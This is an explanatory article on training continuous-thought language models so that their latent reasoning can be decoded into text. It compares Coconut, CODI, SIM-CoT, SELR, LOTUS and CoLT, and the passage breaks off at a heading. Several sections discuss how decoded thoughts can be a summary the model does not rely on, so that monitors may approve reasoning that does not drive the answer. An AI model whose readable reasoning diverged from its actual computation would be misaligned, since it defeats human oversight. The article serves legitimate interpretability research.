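# Training continuous thoughts to stay translatable into text: decoding losses and what they show about a model's reasoning

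## What continuous thoughts are and why they are hard to read

A continuous thought is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that a language model uses in place of written reasoning. The model passes it on to later computation without turning it into a word. This is called latent reasoning, and it is faster than writing the steps down but leaves nothing for a person to read. Several training schemes try to recover the text by adding a second penalty, a decoding loss, which is high when a decoder fails to produce the written reasoning from the thoughts. The decoded text can look like a full account of how the model reached its answer, but whether it is one depends on what the thoughts do in the computation.

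### From written steps to vectors

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token (the token's embedding), runs the whole sequence of vectors through its layers, and ends with one vector at each position. The vector at the last position is the last hidden state, h. A final layer, the LM head, multiplies h by a matrix W and so gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

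p(next token) = softmax(Wh)

The model picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

In chain of thought, the model uses this loop to reason, writing out its steps before the answer. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks how far Walt walks on Wednesday if he walks 4 miles on Monday, six times as many on Tuesday, and 41 miles in total from Monday through Wednesday. A model that reasons in text might write 4×6=24, then 4+24=28, then 41−28=13, and then answer 13. Each token it writes becomes an input for the tokens that follow, so the model can refer back to the 24 when it adds 4.

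Picking a token discards almost everything in h. Of some fifty thousand candidates in the vocabulary of GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that much of this research uses, one survives. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, left the picking out. Their method, Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), begins like any other: the model reads the question x and a marker that opens the latent stretch. It then takes the last hidden state at that position and appends it to the sequence, in the slot where the next token's embedding would go. It runs through its layers again, now with this extra vector as input, and gets a new last hidden state, which it appends in turn. After K rounds a closing marker switches the model back to ordinary tokens and it writes the answer. If H stands for a pass through the model that returns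 the last hidden state, the k-th thought is

zₖ = H(x, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁)

and the answer loss, the penalty for giving low probability to the correct answer a, is −log p(a | x, z₁, …, z_K). Experimenters usually fix K beforehand. On arithmetic, six is common.

On an Nvidia A100 chip, Hao and colleagues found that GPT-2 took 0.26 seconds per grade-school word problem with written steps and 0.09 seconds with Coconut. The whole chain is also differentiable, because the model doesn't pick a token between thoughts. Gradient descent can therefore trace an error in the answer back through every thought and adjust the weights that produced it. Any other penalty that depends on the thoughts, including a decoding loss, can reshape them in the same way.

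### GSM8k-Aug

Most experiments on continuous thoughts use GSM8k-Aug, a training set of about 385,000 arithmetic word problems. It is derived from GSM8K, which has about 7,000 training problems with solutions in English. Those solutions contain calculator annotations, which are equations such as 5*12=60 between double angle brackets. According to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), hard-coded rules and a finetuned language model generated the annotations, rather than human contractors, and sometimes left a line without one.

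Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, prompted GPT-4 80,000 times with sample problems from GSM8K, asking for five new problems each time. They removed malformed entries and those whose steps did not end at the stated answer, which left 379,000 problems (later papers count 385,620). They kept only the equations for the model whose reasoning they wanted to internalise, because their method spread the reasoning over the network's layers, so longer chains needed more layers. Later work on continuous thoughts reused these equations.

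In a typical entry, a company has 600 employees, 30% get a promotion and 10% get a bonus, and the task is to find how many get neither. The entire reasoning is 600\*30/100=180, 600\*10/100=60, 180+60=240, 600−240=360. The average chain is about 20 tokens long. In most of this literature, then, "the text of the reasoning" is a short row of equations, so a decoded step is easy to mark right or wrong. But experiments on this set show little about decoding plans, doubts or motives, because the training text contains none.

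### Coconut and CODI

GSM8k-Aug supplies equations but no target vectors for the continuous thoughts, and nobody knows what the right vector for 4×6=24 would be. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the answer alone, leaving gradient descent to find useful thoughts. The model solved 14.4% of the test problems, slightly fewer than the 16.5% it solved with no reasoning.

Coconut worked when trained with a curriculum adapted from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024). That method starts with a model that writes its full chain, then keeps training it while deleting tokens from the front of the chain, a few at a time, until only the answer remains. Coconut deletes a whole step at a time and, on arithmetic, replaces each step with two thoughts. For Walt's problem, training would begin with all three equations in writing. In the next stage, the model would produce two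 thoughts and then write 4+24=28 and 41−28=13. It would then produce four thoughts before writing 41−28=13, and in the last stage six thoughts before the answer. The curriculum raised accuracy to 34.1%, against 42.9% for a model that writes its steps.

The loss at each stage covers only the remaining text, not the question or the thoughts. Training therefore improves the first two thoughts only insofar as they help predict 4+24=28 and the text after it. A vector from which anyone could read off 4×6=24 would satisfy this objective, but so would any other vector that makes the later equations likely. Hao and colleagues state that the objective does not push a thought to compress the step it replaced. They consider this an advantage, because the model may find a better representation of the step than human language. Once thoughts have replaced all the equations, the loss covers only the answer.

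Shen and colleagues blamed Coconut's remaining gap on forgetting between stages, and did away with the stages. In their method, CODI, one network plays teacher and student at once. As teacher it learns to write the equations and the answer. As student it reads the question, produces six thoughts and learns to write the answer. A third loss links the two roles at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". By the time the teacher reaches that colon it has taken in the written steps, so its hidden states there should carry what the steps amount to. The loss is the distance between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at the colon, averaged over the M layers of the network:

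L = (1/M) Σ |h_teacher − h_student|

This term adjusts only the student's side, moving it towards the teacher's. The teacher's chain leaves out the last equation, here 41−28=13, because otherwise the colon could simply copy the 13. Including that equation lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%, and removing the distance term lowered it to 24.5%. The full method's 43.7% was close to the 44.1% that GPT-2 reached with written steps, but the gap was wider on the larger LLaMA-3.2-1B, at 55.6% against 61.6%.

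CODI thus trains the thoughts only through losses at the colon and the answer. The six thoughts have no targets of their own, so the model could distribute the reasoning among them in any order and barely use some of them. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe that neither Coconut nor CODI specifies which thought should hold which step. They add an auxiliary decoder that has to produce the k-th written step from the k-th thought during training, partly because thoughts without such supervision sometimes collapse into near copies of one another.

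### Reading a thought through the LM head

The easiest way to read a thought is to decode it as if the model were about to output a token. A thought z is a last hidden state, so we can compute softmax(Wz), even though the model never does this during latent reasoning. The result is a ranking of single tokens.

Shen and colleagues did this for Walt's problem with a trained CODI model and listed the top five tokens at each position. The marker that opens the latent stretch gave 24. The second, fourth and sixth thoughts gave 28, while the first, third and fifth gave punctuation, such as an exclamation mark or a pair of closing brackets. The model then correctly answered 13.

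This is encouraging because 24 and 28 are the two intermediate results, in the right order. It is also a little odd, because no plus or times sign appears, 28 turns up three times, and half of the thoughts decode to punctuation. Shen and colleagues guess that the punctuation may be a placeholder while a calculation is under way. The runners-up to 28 include 32 and the word "self", and the 13 is in none of the lists.

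Applying the LM head to a thought can give only fragments of text, because it turns one vector into one distribution over tokens for a single position. Writing a sentence or an equation requires a loop in which each token conditions the next. If a thought did hold the whole of 4×6=24, the pieces could at best appear in the same list of likely tokens, without their order in the equation. The thoughts also weren't trained to be read this way. The LM head was trained on hidden states from which the model was about to write a word, but Coconut and CODI never train the thoughts to predict words. In CODI, a small extra network also transforms each hidden state before it goes back into the model, so the LM head reads a somewhat different vector from the one that later computation receives. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, add that the information relevant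 to the reasoning is often spread over many dimensions of a thought and over several thoughts, so reading one vector at a time gives only a partial picture.

Still, the fragments often match the reference steps. Among problems that CODI answered correctly, Shen and colleagues found the right intermediate results for 97.1% of chains with one intermediate result, 83.9% of those with two and 75.0% of those with three. The test is lenient because it accepts a match anywhere in the top five and leaves out problems the model got wrong.

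Training on the answer can also make readable vectors unreadable. In a 2023 experiment by Deng and colleagues, a network learned to predict a teacher's hidden states and to label each one with the token it stood for in the written chain. For a problem with the steps 10\*2=20 and 10+20=30, the labels spelled out both equations exactly. The researchers then trained the complete system further on answers alone. Accuracy roughly doubled, to 21.9%, but the labels for the same problem turned into strings such as "rewrite HELPonialrunnerGreek". That system passed its vectors up through the layers instead of feeding them back as inputs, but its training has the same weakness as Coconut's and CODI's, because an answer loss does nothing to keep the vectors readable. A decoding loss is the direct way to keep them readable.

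Keeping thoughts readable is less useful, however, if they can contain readable content that the model doesn't use. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the LM-head reading on a control model trained on Coconut's curriculum with learned filler tokens in place of the thoughts, so no hidden state was ever fed back as an input. Intermediate results still appeared at the filler positions, and at a higher rate than in CODI, although the control solved only 26.4% of the arithmetic problems, compared with CODI's 41.8%.

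### Decodability and reliance

A passenger who sees a driver make every turn shown on the navigation screen can't tell whether the driver is following the screen or driving from memory. Watching more turns won't help, because the driver would make the same turns either way. Putting a different route on the screen would show which it is. The driver would end up somewhere else if she depends on the screen, and would carry on as before if she is driving from memory.

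Decodability is how well a decoder can recover the reasoning text from the continuous thoughts. In the analogy, it is how well the passenger can read the route off the screen. Reliance is how much the answer changes when someone alters the content of a thought, just as the car's path may change when someone alters the screen. A parallel summary is decodable content that describes a solution but does not affect the answer, like a correct route that the driver ignores.

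The design of models with continuous thoughts allows for a parallel summary. The answer's probability is p(a | x, z₁, …, z_K), which depends on the question x as well as the thoughts. While writing the answer, the model can use phrases from the question, such as "6 times as many" and "41 miles", as easily as it can use its thoughts, so some or all of the computation may bypass the thoughts.

The LM-head reading, like any method that looks for correlations between thoughts and text, measures only decodability. Measuring reliance requires an intervention. Li and colleagues, for instance, set one thought to zero, run the rest of the computation, and count how often the final answer changes. This removes everything in the thought instead of changing only the content that a decoder reads, so the answer could change even if the model doesn't use that content. Aswal and colleagues find that a thought's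 influence on the output is graded and often concentrates in a few directions of the vector, which need not be the ones that a decoder reads.

A decoding loss directly rewards a model for producing continuous thoughts that can be decoded into text, but at most indirectly for relying on the decoded content. The central question about these training schemes is therefore whether the decoded text describes the computation that the answer depends on, or is a summary that the model has learned to produce alongside it. This matters for oversight because written reasoning, though imperfect, gives a monitor something to check for harmful or misaligned behaviour, and latent reasoning removes it. Decoded text can fill the gap only if it describes what drives the answer. Otherwise, a monitor may approve a sound-looking chain while the model acts on something else.

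## Losses that tie each thought to a written step

A step-decoding loss trains a model to produce continuous thoughts from which a decoder can recover the matching written steps. The decoder receives a thought, and the less probable it makes the correct step, the higher the loss. This requires no target vector for the step, because any vector that lets the decoder recover the step gives a low loss. The methods below differ mainly in the decoder, which can be a second language model, the reasoning model itself, or only that model's LM head.

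### SIM-CoT and its auxiliary decoder

SIM-CoT (Wei et al.) adds a step-decoding loss to an existing latent reasoner such as Coconut or CODI. The reasoner still computes each thought zₖ from the question and earlier thoughts, and generates the answer after K thoughts.

During training, a second language model with the same architecture runs alongside the reasoner. For the k-th thought, this auxiliary decoder receives a sequence that begins with zₖ and continues with the words of the k-th written step. It looks those words up in the reasoner's embedding table, but its layers and its LM head are its own. Its input contains neither the question nor the other thoughts nor the other steps. The probability of the whole written chain is therefore a product with one factor per thought, where sₖ is the k-th step:

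p(s₁, …, s_K | z₁, …, z_K) = p(s₁ | z₁) × … × p(s_K | z_K)

Because each factor depends on a single thought, z₃ cannot compensate for information missing from z₂. The loss therefore determines which step each thought must encode.

Each factor is in turn a product over the tokens of the step. SIM-CoT trains the decoder with teacher forcing: when the decoder predicts the third token of a step, its input contains the correct first and second tokens, whatever the decoder itself would have put there. If yₖ,ₜ is the t-th token of step k, the loss for thought k is

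L_step,k = −Σₜ log p(yₖ,ₜ | zₖ, yₖ,₁, …, yₖ,ₜ₋₁)

The position of zₖ itself adds nothing to the loss, because no word in the vocabulary would be correct there. Adding up the losses of all K thoughts gives L_step. The answer loss is unchanged, and training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

L = λ_step L_step + λ_ans L_ans

When Wei and colleagues build on Coconut, they keep its curriculum, with three epochs (passes through the training data) per stage and another 15 after the last replacement. They also keep Coconut's two vectors per step, so each zₖ in the formulas stands for a pair of vectors in that version.

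### The watermelon problem

Wei and colleagues illustrate the method with a word problem about 120 watermelons. The decoder turns the trained model's four thoughts into four equations. The first, 0.3×120=36, gives the number of melons in an initial harvest, and the second, 120−36=84, gives the number left. The third, 3/4×84=63, takes three quarters of the remainder, and the fourth, 84−63=21, gives the answer.

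This table gives invented probabilities for the second thought, z₂, partway through training. For simplicity, each number or symbol counts as one token.

| Token to predict | Decoder's input | Invented probability p | Penalty, −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | z₂ | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| − | z₂, 120 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 36 | z₂, 120 − | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| = | z₂, 120 − 36 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 84 | z₂, 120 − 36 = | 0.95 | 0.05 |

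The penalties add up to 1.37, which is the loss for this thought. Equivalently, the five probabilities multiply to 0.254, and −ln 0.254 is 1.37.

Almost nine tenths of the loss comes from 120 and 36. The decoder receives neither the question, which contains 120, nor the first step, which produces 36, so it can only get these numbers from z₂ or by guessing. The way to lower the loss is to change z₂ so that it carries both numbers in a form the decoder can use. If the decoder gave each number a probability of 0.90, the loss would fall to 0.38.

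The last row is different because teacher forcing has already given the decoder 120−36= by the time it has to predict 84, and a language model that can subtract can finish the step without more information from z₂. The 84 therefore adds little to the loss whether or not the thought contains it. As a result, the step loss trains the reasoner more strongly to encode a calculation's inputs than its result, although the reasoner needs the result for its next step. The loss on the next thought does add some pressure to compute the result, since the decoder has to get the 84 in 3/4×84=63 from z₃. The reasoner must have worked it out by then, in z₂ or elsewhere.

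The loss also works against the collapse of thoughts into near copies. If z₁ and z₂ were identical, the decoder would give each equation the same probability in both cases. The probabilities of two different equations can add up to at most 1, so the two losses would have the smallest total when each equation had probability one half. That total is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. With two distinct thoughts, the total can be close to zero.

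The weights λ_step and λ_ans matter because the two losses cover very different amounts of text. Suppose the other three thoughts have losses of 0.90, 1.60 and 0.80, which brings L_step to 4.67. If the reasoner gives the correct answer, 21, a probability of 0.70, the answer loss is 0.36. With equal weights, the steps then contribute 93% of the total. Averaging over the steps' 22 tokens would shrink the step loss to 0.21, less than the answer loss. SIM-CoT's formula sums the token losses, while its pseudocode divides by the number of tokens, so the same λ_step can give the steps a very different share of the total loss.

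### How the loss changes the reasoner

In SIM-CoT, the step loss changes the thoughts as well as the decoder. Training only the decoder would teach it to read the thoughts but leave them unchanged. Here the gradient runs from the step loss back through the decoder's layers to the decoder's first input, zₖ, and from there, as with the answer loss, into the reasoner's weights and the earlier thoughts. In the watermelon problem, the penalty on the 36 in the second equation can change z₁ so that the first result is easier to pass on.

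The first thought therefore receives gradients from all four step losses and the answer loss, while the fourth receives them only from its own step loss and the answer loss. Each thought is assigned one step, but most are also trained by the losses on later steps. The step loss requires a thought to contain enough information for the decoder to produce its step, but doesn't limit what else the thought may contain.

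The decoder trains at the same time as the reasoner, so the two can adapt to each other and could settle on a code that would be hard for another decoder to translate. A good match between them may also matter for training. When Wei and colleagues paired a 1-billion-parameter reasoner with a decoder of three or eight billion parameters, accuracy was lower than when they trained the reasoner without a decoder. One explanation they offer is that a reasoner and a decoder that start from the same model already have compatible representations.

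After training, the reasoner no longer needs the decoder. Without it, the reasoner produces its thoughts and answer with the same amount of computation as the method it builds on. Anyone who wants to read the thoughts can keep the decoder and feed them to it one at a time, which is how Wei and colleagues got the watermelon equations. Unlike in training, the decoder has no correct words to continue from, so it continues from its own output. That output is never fed back to the reasoner, so decoding the thoughts doesn't change the answer.

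Every problem gets the same number of thoughts, but the number of steps varies, and most problems in GSM8k-Aug have two to four steps. Wei and colleagues report that the thoughts left over at the end just repeat the final prediction, and they omit those thoughts from their illustrations.

### Heima's separate decoders and SELR's single model

Using a second model to produce explanations makes training more demanding. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* that the second model's explanation may not match the first model's reasoning. Their main example is Heima, an earlier system for answering questions about images.

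As Zhao and colleagues describe it, Heima starts from written chains with three parts: a summary of the problem, a caption for the image, and the reasoning itself. It compresses each part into a special thinking token. When they reimplemented Heima, they converted the parts one at a time, training for one epoch on each, and then trained for one more epoch at a lower learning rate. A separate decoder turns each thinking token back into text, so reading a complete chain requires three decoders in addition to the model that produces the tokens. The decoders are based on an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which is more than twice the size of Zhao and colleagues' own model for the same task.

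Zhao and colleagues call such decoders post hoc. If the term means that the decoders learn to interpret thoughts that are already fixed, their loss can improve the decoders but, unlike SIM-CoT's, cannot make the thoughts easier to decode, because no gradient reaches the model that forms them.

The paper's own method, SELR (Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning), uses one model for both jobs. In the first pass, the model receives any image and the question, produces thoughts one after another as Coconut does, and then writes the answer. The answer loss is the average penalty per token of the correct answer.

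In the second pass, the same model with the same weights receives a decoding prompt, which is an instruction to write out the reasoning encoded in the vectors that follow, and then the thoughts from the first pass. It has to produce the written reasoning without the image or the question. Since the thoughts are outputs of the first pass, the gradient flows back through them, and the decoding loss trains the model both to decode thoughts and to form thoughts that it can decode.

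The decoding loss comes in two versions. The single-step loss puts one thought after the prompt and asks for the step that belongs to it:

L_single = −(1/|sᵢ|) log p(sᵢ | prompt, zᵢ)

Here |sᵢ| is the number of tokens in step i. The full-chain loss puts in all the thoughts, however many there are, and asks for the entire chain s:

L_full = −(1/|s|) log p(s | prompt, z₁, z₂, …)

In the watermelon problem, the single-step version puts much the same requirement on z₂ as SIM-CoT does. The full-chain version requires less, because when the model has to produce 36 in the second equation, teacher forcing has already given it the first equation, 0.3×120=36, and it can copy the number. It can also use all the thoughts at once, so the information can be spread across them in any way. The full-chain loss therefore makes the thoughts decodable as a set without tying any one of them to a step.

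The single-step loss requires exactly one thought per step, so during training Zhao and colleagues matched the number of thoughts to the number of written steps in each example. At test time there are no written steps to count. They tried to teach the model to stop producing thoughts on its own, but found this very hard and used a fixed number instead.

SELR also applies the decoding loss to only one step each time an example comes up in training. It draws that step at random, either uniformly or with exponential probabilities that make each step twice as likely as the one before it. For the four watermelon steps, the exponential probabilities are 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. (The formula in the paper, 2ⁱ/(2ᴷ⁺¹−1), gives 2/31, 4/31, 8/31 and 16/31, which add up to 30/31. Changing the denominator to 2ᴷ⁺¹−2 corrects this.) The researchers prefer the exponential draw for arithmetic because it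 favours the last steps, which they consider harder. The first equation is then drawn only once in fifteen times on average, although z₁ still receives gradients through the thoughts that depend on it.

Training in a single stage, with a fixed number of thoughts and an equally weighted sum of the answer loss and the full-chain loss, gave limited results, especially on arithmetic. The preferred version has two stages:

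- In the first stage, the number of thoughts matches the number of steps, and the model trains on the answer loss plus the single-step loss. For arithmetic this takes ten epochs.
- In the second stage, the number of thoughts is fixed. The arithmetic model gets six thoughts for every problem and trains for five epochs on the answer loss plus the full-chain loss. The image model stays with the single-step loss.

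The image model can keep using one thought per part because every chain in its training data has the same three parts that Heima uses. Each part may run to several sentences, and Zhao and colleagues found that asking for the whole text at once made the decoded text worse. The arithmetic model's first stage ties each thought to an equation, but nothing in the second stage maintains that tie.

Zhao and colleagues think that using one model helps keep explanations from diverging from the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. But the answer and the explanation still come from separate passes with different inputs, and only one pass includes the question. Sharing parameters doesn't ensure that the explanation describes the reasoning. A language model uses the same parameters to translate French and to add numbers, but its translations don't describe how it adds. SELR does have a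 practical benefit, because there is no second model to train or store, and anyone who has the reasoner also has the decoder.

### LOTUS and the model's own LM head

SIM-CoT and SELR need an autoregressive decoder because they have to turn one vector into several tokens. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) instead gives each step many vectors, one for every token it might contain, so the LM head can decode each vector directly.

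The LOTUS method inserts six blocks of latent positions between the question and the answer. Each block has 25 positions on the LLaMA models and 13 on GPT-2. Block i stands for step i of the written chain, and position j within the block stands for the j-th token of that step. On a LLaMA model this makes 150 vectors, several times the number of tokens in an average written chain. LOTUS saves time by computing all the positions at once, not by shortening the reasoning.

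The model processes the question once and stores the result. It then runs all the latent positions through its layers together, adds the output to the vectors it started from, and runs them through again. If E stands for the starting vectors, which training adjusts, and f for a pass through the model with the stored question available, then

h⁽⁰⁾ = f(E), and h⁽ᵗ⁾ = f(E + h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) for t = 1, …, R

This is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly on the same positions. The standard setting is R = 6 rounds. In each round, later positions can use information from the question and from earlier positions, so a position in the third block can build on what the second block held in the previous round.

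After the last round, the LM head reads the vector at every position. The step loss is the average penalty over all the tokens of the written steps:

L_step = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(Tᵢ,ⱼ | hᵢ,ⱼ⁽ᴿ⁾)

Tᵢ,ⱼ is the j-th token of step i, and N is the number of tokens included in the loss. Positions beyond the end of a step carry no loss, and if a step has more tokens than its block has positions, the extra tokens are dropped. Fan and colleagues add this loss to the answer loss with a weight of 0.05. To compute the answer loss, they insert the finished vectors into the latent slots and let the model write the answer from them. This computation does not use the tokens that the LM head assigns to the vectors.

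Training starts with a model that already writes out its steps. Each epoch turns one more step into a latent block and adds one more round, until there are six of each. Six blocks are enough for 99% of the training problems, and for longer ones the model writes the remaining steps as text. When the steps were full sentences instead of equations, Fan and colleagues doubled the width of each block to 50.

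In the watermelon problem, the tokens of 120−36=84 are assigned to the first five positions of the second block, so the LM head has to produce 84 from the fifth vector alone. This resolves the ambiguity in the last row of the worked example, where SIM-CoT's decoder could do the subtraction itself once it had 120−36=. The LM head is a single matrix multiplication and doesn't receive the earlier tokens, so it can't do the subtraction. If it produces 84, the vector already contained 84 in a form that a linear layer can read.

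The tradeoff is that LOTUS is less able to keep the whole equation consistent, because its loss scores each position separately. Suppose half of the training solutions to problems of this kind use 120−36=84 and half use 0.7×120=84, and the model can't tell which to expect. The best it can do under this loss is to split its probability evenly wherever the equations differ, between 120 and 0.7, then between minus and times, then between 36 and 120. Picking one token per position could then produce 120×36=84, which belongs to neither solution. SIM-CoT's decoder would not have this problem, because its choice of sign depends on the first number.

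Fan and colleagues respond that although the loss treats the positions as independent, the model computes the vectors jointly. The step loss only requires the model to put probability on the right tokens at each position. The answer loss favours sets of vectors that work together, since the model has to produce the correct answer from all of them. Because LOTUS never picks tokens from the latent positions, a garbled equation in the readout need not affect the answer. This is a good defence of LOTUS as a way of solving problems, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to read the thoughts, because it relies on the model being able to answer correctly even when the readout is wrong.

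### LOTUS-aux and the case against an auxiliary decoder

To find out how much the LM head contributes, Fan and colleagues built a second version, LOTUS-aux, with the same blocks and rounds but a SIM-CoT-style auxiliary decoder. The decoder starts as a full-size copy of the reasoner and trains along with it. Smaller decoders made training unstable. In round t, the decoder receives all the vectors of block t and is trained to produce step t with teacher forcing. LOTUS applies its loss to all blocks after the last round, whereas LOTUS-aux applies the decoder loss to each block in its own round. This schedule gave better accuracy, possibly because it shortens the gradient's path back through the decoder and the rounds.

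The decoder takes the earlier tokens into account when it predicts each new one, which avoids the problem of mixed equations. Fan and colleagues still have two objections to the decoder.

One drawback of auxiliary decoders is that the training signal from the written steps no longer passes directly through the LM head, the output layer that produces the answer. In LOTUS, the step loss and the answer loss both go through this layer, so the thoughts have to represent the number 36 in a way that the layer decodes as "36". With an auxiliary decoder, the thoughts only need to be decodable by a separate model that isn't used at inference.

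The other objection is that the decoder is trained with teacher forcing, which means it always continues from correct words. When someone later uses it to read a thought, it has to continue from its own words, which it never did in training, and an early mistake changes the input for every word after it.

The second objection applies mainly to reading the thoughts. LOTUS-aux, like LOTUS, writes its answers without decoding the thoughts, so decoding errors can't affect the answer. But teacher forcing does affect the thoughts themselves, because it lets the decoder compute results that the thoughts then don't have to contain.

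The first objection is about format, and sharing the LM head achieves less than it may seem to. To produce an answer, the model runs its layers over the thoughts and applies the head to the outputs at the answer's positions, not to the thoughts themselves. A vector could therefore hold an 84 in the directions that the head picks up while the layers use other directions. The findings of Aswal and colleagues on earlier latent reasoners make this possibility hard to dismiss. The two versions were about equally accurate on the largest model, which has three billion parameters, but LOTUS-aux was less accurate on the smaller ones.

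### CoLT's three losses for questions about images

Equations are convenient targets because they divide naturally into steps. *CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about images, where the written reasoning is ordinary prose. Its reasoner, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3-VL family, produces three thoughts, so training divides each written chain into three consecutive pieces of about equal length and treats them as steps. The auxiliary decoder has only 0.6 billion parameters and shares the reasoner's vocabulary.

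CoLT adds three losses to the answer loss, each with a weight of 0.2. In the forward loss, the decoder receives a thought and has to produce the next piece of the text, so the first thought is paired with the second piece. SIM-CoT instead trains a thought to encode the step that it replaces. According to the published formula, CoLT's decoder produces the first piece from a vector that precedes the three thoughts, and it produces no text from the third thought.

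The backward loss goes from text to vector. The decoder reads a piece of the written reasoning, and its last hidden state should point in the same direction as the next thought. A third loss, which needs no decoder, trains a small network to predict each thought from the one before it, on the idea that each thought should follow from the last.

Hu and colleagues block the backward loss's gradient at the thought to keep the thoughts from collapsing towards trivial decoder outputs. The loss then adjusts only the decoder, and it can influence the reasoner only through the forward loss, which uses the same decoder. Yet they report that adding the backward loss without the forward loss raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 63.6% to 69.3%. The published formula can't account for that gain, so the actual training may have differed from it.

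CoLT drops the decoder when it answers questions. For two example problems, Hu and colleagues brought it back to turn the thoughts into text.

The table compares the six methods. "Decoder" here means whatever turns a thought into text, including an LM head.

| Method | What the decoder receives | Shares weights with the reasoner? | Thoughts per written step | Kept for reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
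| SIM-CoT | One thought and the earlier words of its step | Only the token embeddings | One (two vectors when built on Coconut) | Optional; answering doesn't need it |
| SELR | A decoding prompt, one thought or all of them, and the earlier words of the text | Yes, it is the same model | One with the single-step loss; six for the whole chain in the final arithmetic stage | Yes, as part of the reasoner |
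| Heima | The thinking token for one part of the chain | No, each part has its own decoder | One | Yes, reading is its purpose |
| LOTUS | The vector at one position, without any words | Yes, it is the reasoner's LM head | A block of 25 vectors (13 on GPT-2) | Yes, as part of the reasoner |
| LOTUS-aux | A block of vectors and the earlier words of its step | No, it starts as a copy and trains separately | A block of 25 vectors (13 on GPT-2) | Optional; answering doesn't need it |
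| CoLT | One thought and the earlier words of the next step | No, it is a smaller model | One for each third of the chain | Optional; answering doesn't need it |

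## Thought spaces built by compressing and reconstructing text

SIM-CoT, SELR and LOTUS start with a model that produces thoughts and then train those thoughts to be more translatable into text. In other methods, an encoder first compresses written reasoning into a code made of a few vectors, and a decoder learns to recover the text from it. A reasoning model then learns to generate such codes from the question, and these serve as its continuous thoughts.

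Training in this order provides a target vector for each piece of reasoning, which Coconut and CODI lacked. In SIM-CoT, the gradient from the decoding loss reaches the reasoner, but here it trains only the encoder and decoder, and the reasoner learns by imitating the encoder's codes. A thought close enough to one of these codes will decode into sensible text, whether or not the model uses the thought to answer.

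### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder that learns to turn a text r into a code z, and a decoder that learns to reproduce r from z. The reconstruction loss is −log p(r | z), computed token by token with teacher forcing, as in SIM-CoT.

A plain autoencoder can arrange its codes in any way that makes copying easy, so two similar chains can have distant codes, and a point between two codes can decode to nonsense. This is a problem when a reasoning model has to generate a code, rather than just store text in it, because the model will never match the code exactly. A variational autoencoder (VAE) addresses this by smoothing the space. For each number in the code, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw, μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Since the draw differs each time, the decoder has to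 map the neighbourhood of μ to the same text.

The encoder could defeat this by shrinking σ to almost nothing. A second term in the loss discourages it:

L_VAE = E[−log p(r | z)] + β KL(q(z | r) ‖ N(0, I))

Here q(z | r) is the encoder's distribution over codes for the text r, and N(0, I) is the standard Gaussian. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. For a single number in the code, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero only if μ = 0 and σ = 1. If the divergence were zero for every number, the codes would carry no information about the text. The two terms of the loss therefore conflict, and β sets the balance between them.

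The two systems described below both set β to 0.00001, which makes the second term very weak. For a code of 4,096 numbers, each with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the divergence is 0.82 per number and about 3,350 in total, but after weighting it adds only 0.03 to the loss. The decoder adds the same amount when it gives one correct token a probability of 97%. Both systems therefore have to get most of their smoothing another way, by deliberately corrupting the encoder's input and the codes during training.

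### Flow matching from noise to code

Once the encoder has produced a code for every training chain, a model can be trained to predict the code from the question. But a problem can have several valid chains, and a model that minimises the squared distance to all of their codes will output the average, which may not decode to any of the chains. In *LaDiR*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried direct prediction on an arithmetic puzzle, and the model solved 46.0% of the problems, compared with 73.5% for flow matching.

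Flow matching, the subject of *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022), starts from random noise and moves it gradually to a code. For training, we take a code z̄ and some Gaussian noise ε of the same shape, and pick a point on the straight line between them:

z_t = (1 − t)ε + t z̄

At t = 0 the point is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the code. A point that travels along the line at constant speed has the velocity z̄ − ε. The network v receives the point, the time t and the question q, and has to predict this velocity:

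L_FM = E ‖v(z_t, t, q) − (z̄ − ε)‖²

*Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) describes this training as regression onto a known velocity. The network isn't given the noise and code that produced the point, so its best prediction is the average velocity over all the pairs that could have produced it. Near pure noise, this average points towards a blend of the valid codes. As the point moves, it gets closer to some codes than to others, and the predicted velocity points increasingly towards those. Different starting noise can therefore lead to different valid chains.

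To generate a code, the model starts from fresh noise, predicts a velocity, moves the point a short distance in that direction, and repeats. This is Euler's method. With S steps, each update is

z_{t+1/S} = z_t + (1/S) v(z_t, t, q)

This example of one step uses invented numbers and a two-dimensional code. Suppose the noise is (−0.8, 0.6) and the code is (1.2, −0.4), so the true velocity is (2.0, −1.0). At t = 0.25 the point is at (−0.3, 0.35). If the network predicts a velocity of (1.6, −0.8), the loss is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. With 20 steps, each step adds a twentieth of the predicted velocity to the point, which moves it to (−0.22, 0.31). The true velocity would have moved it along the straight line to (−0.20, 0.30).

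### LaDiR's sentence blocks

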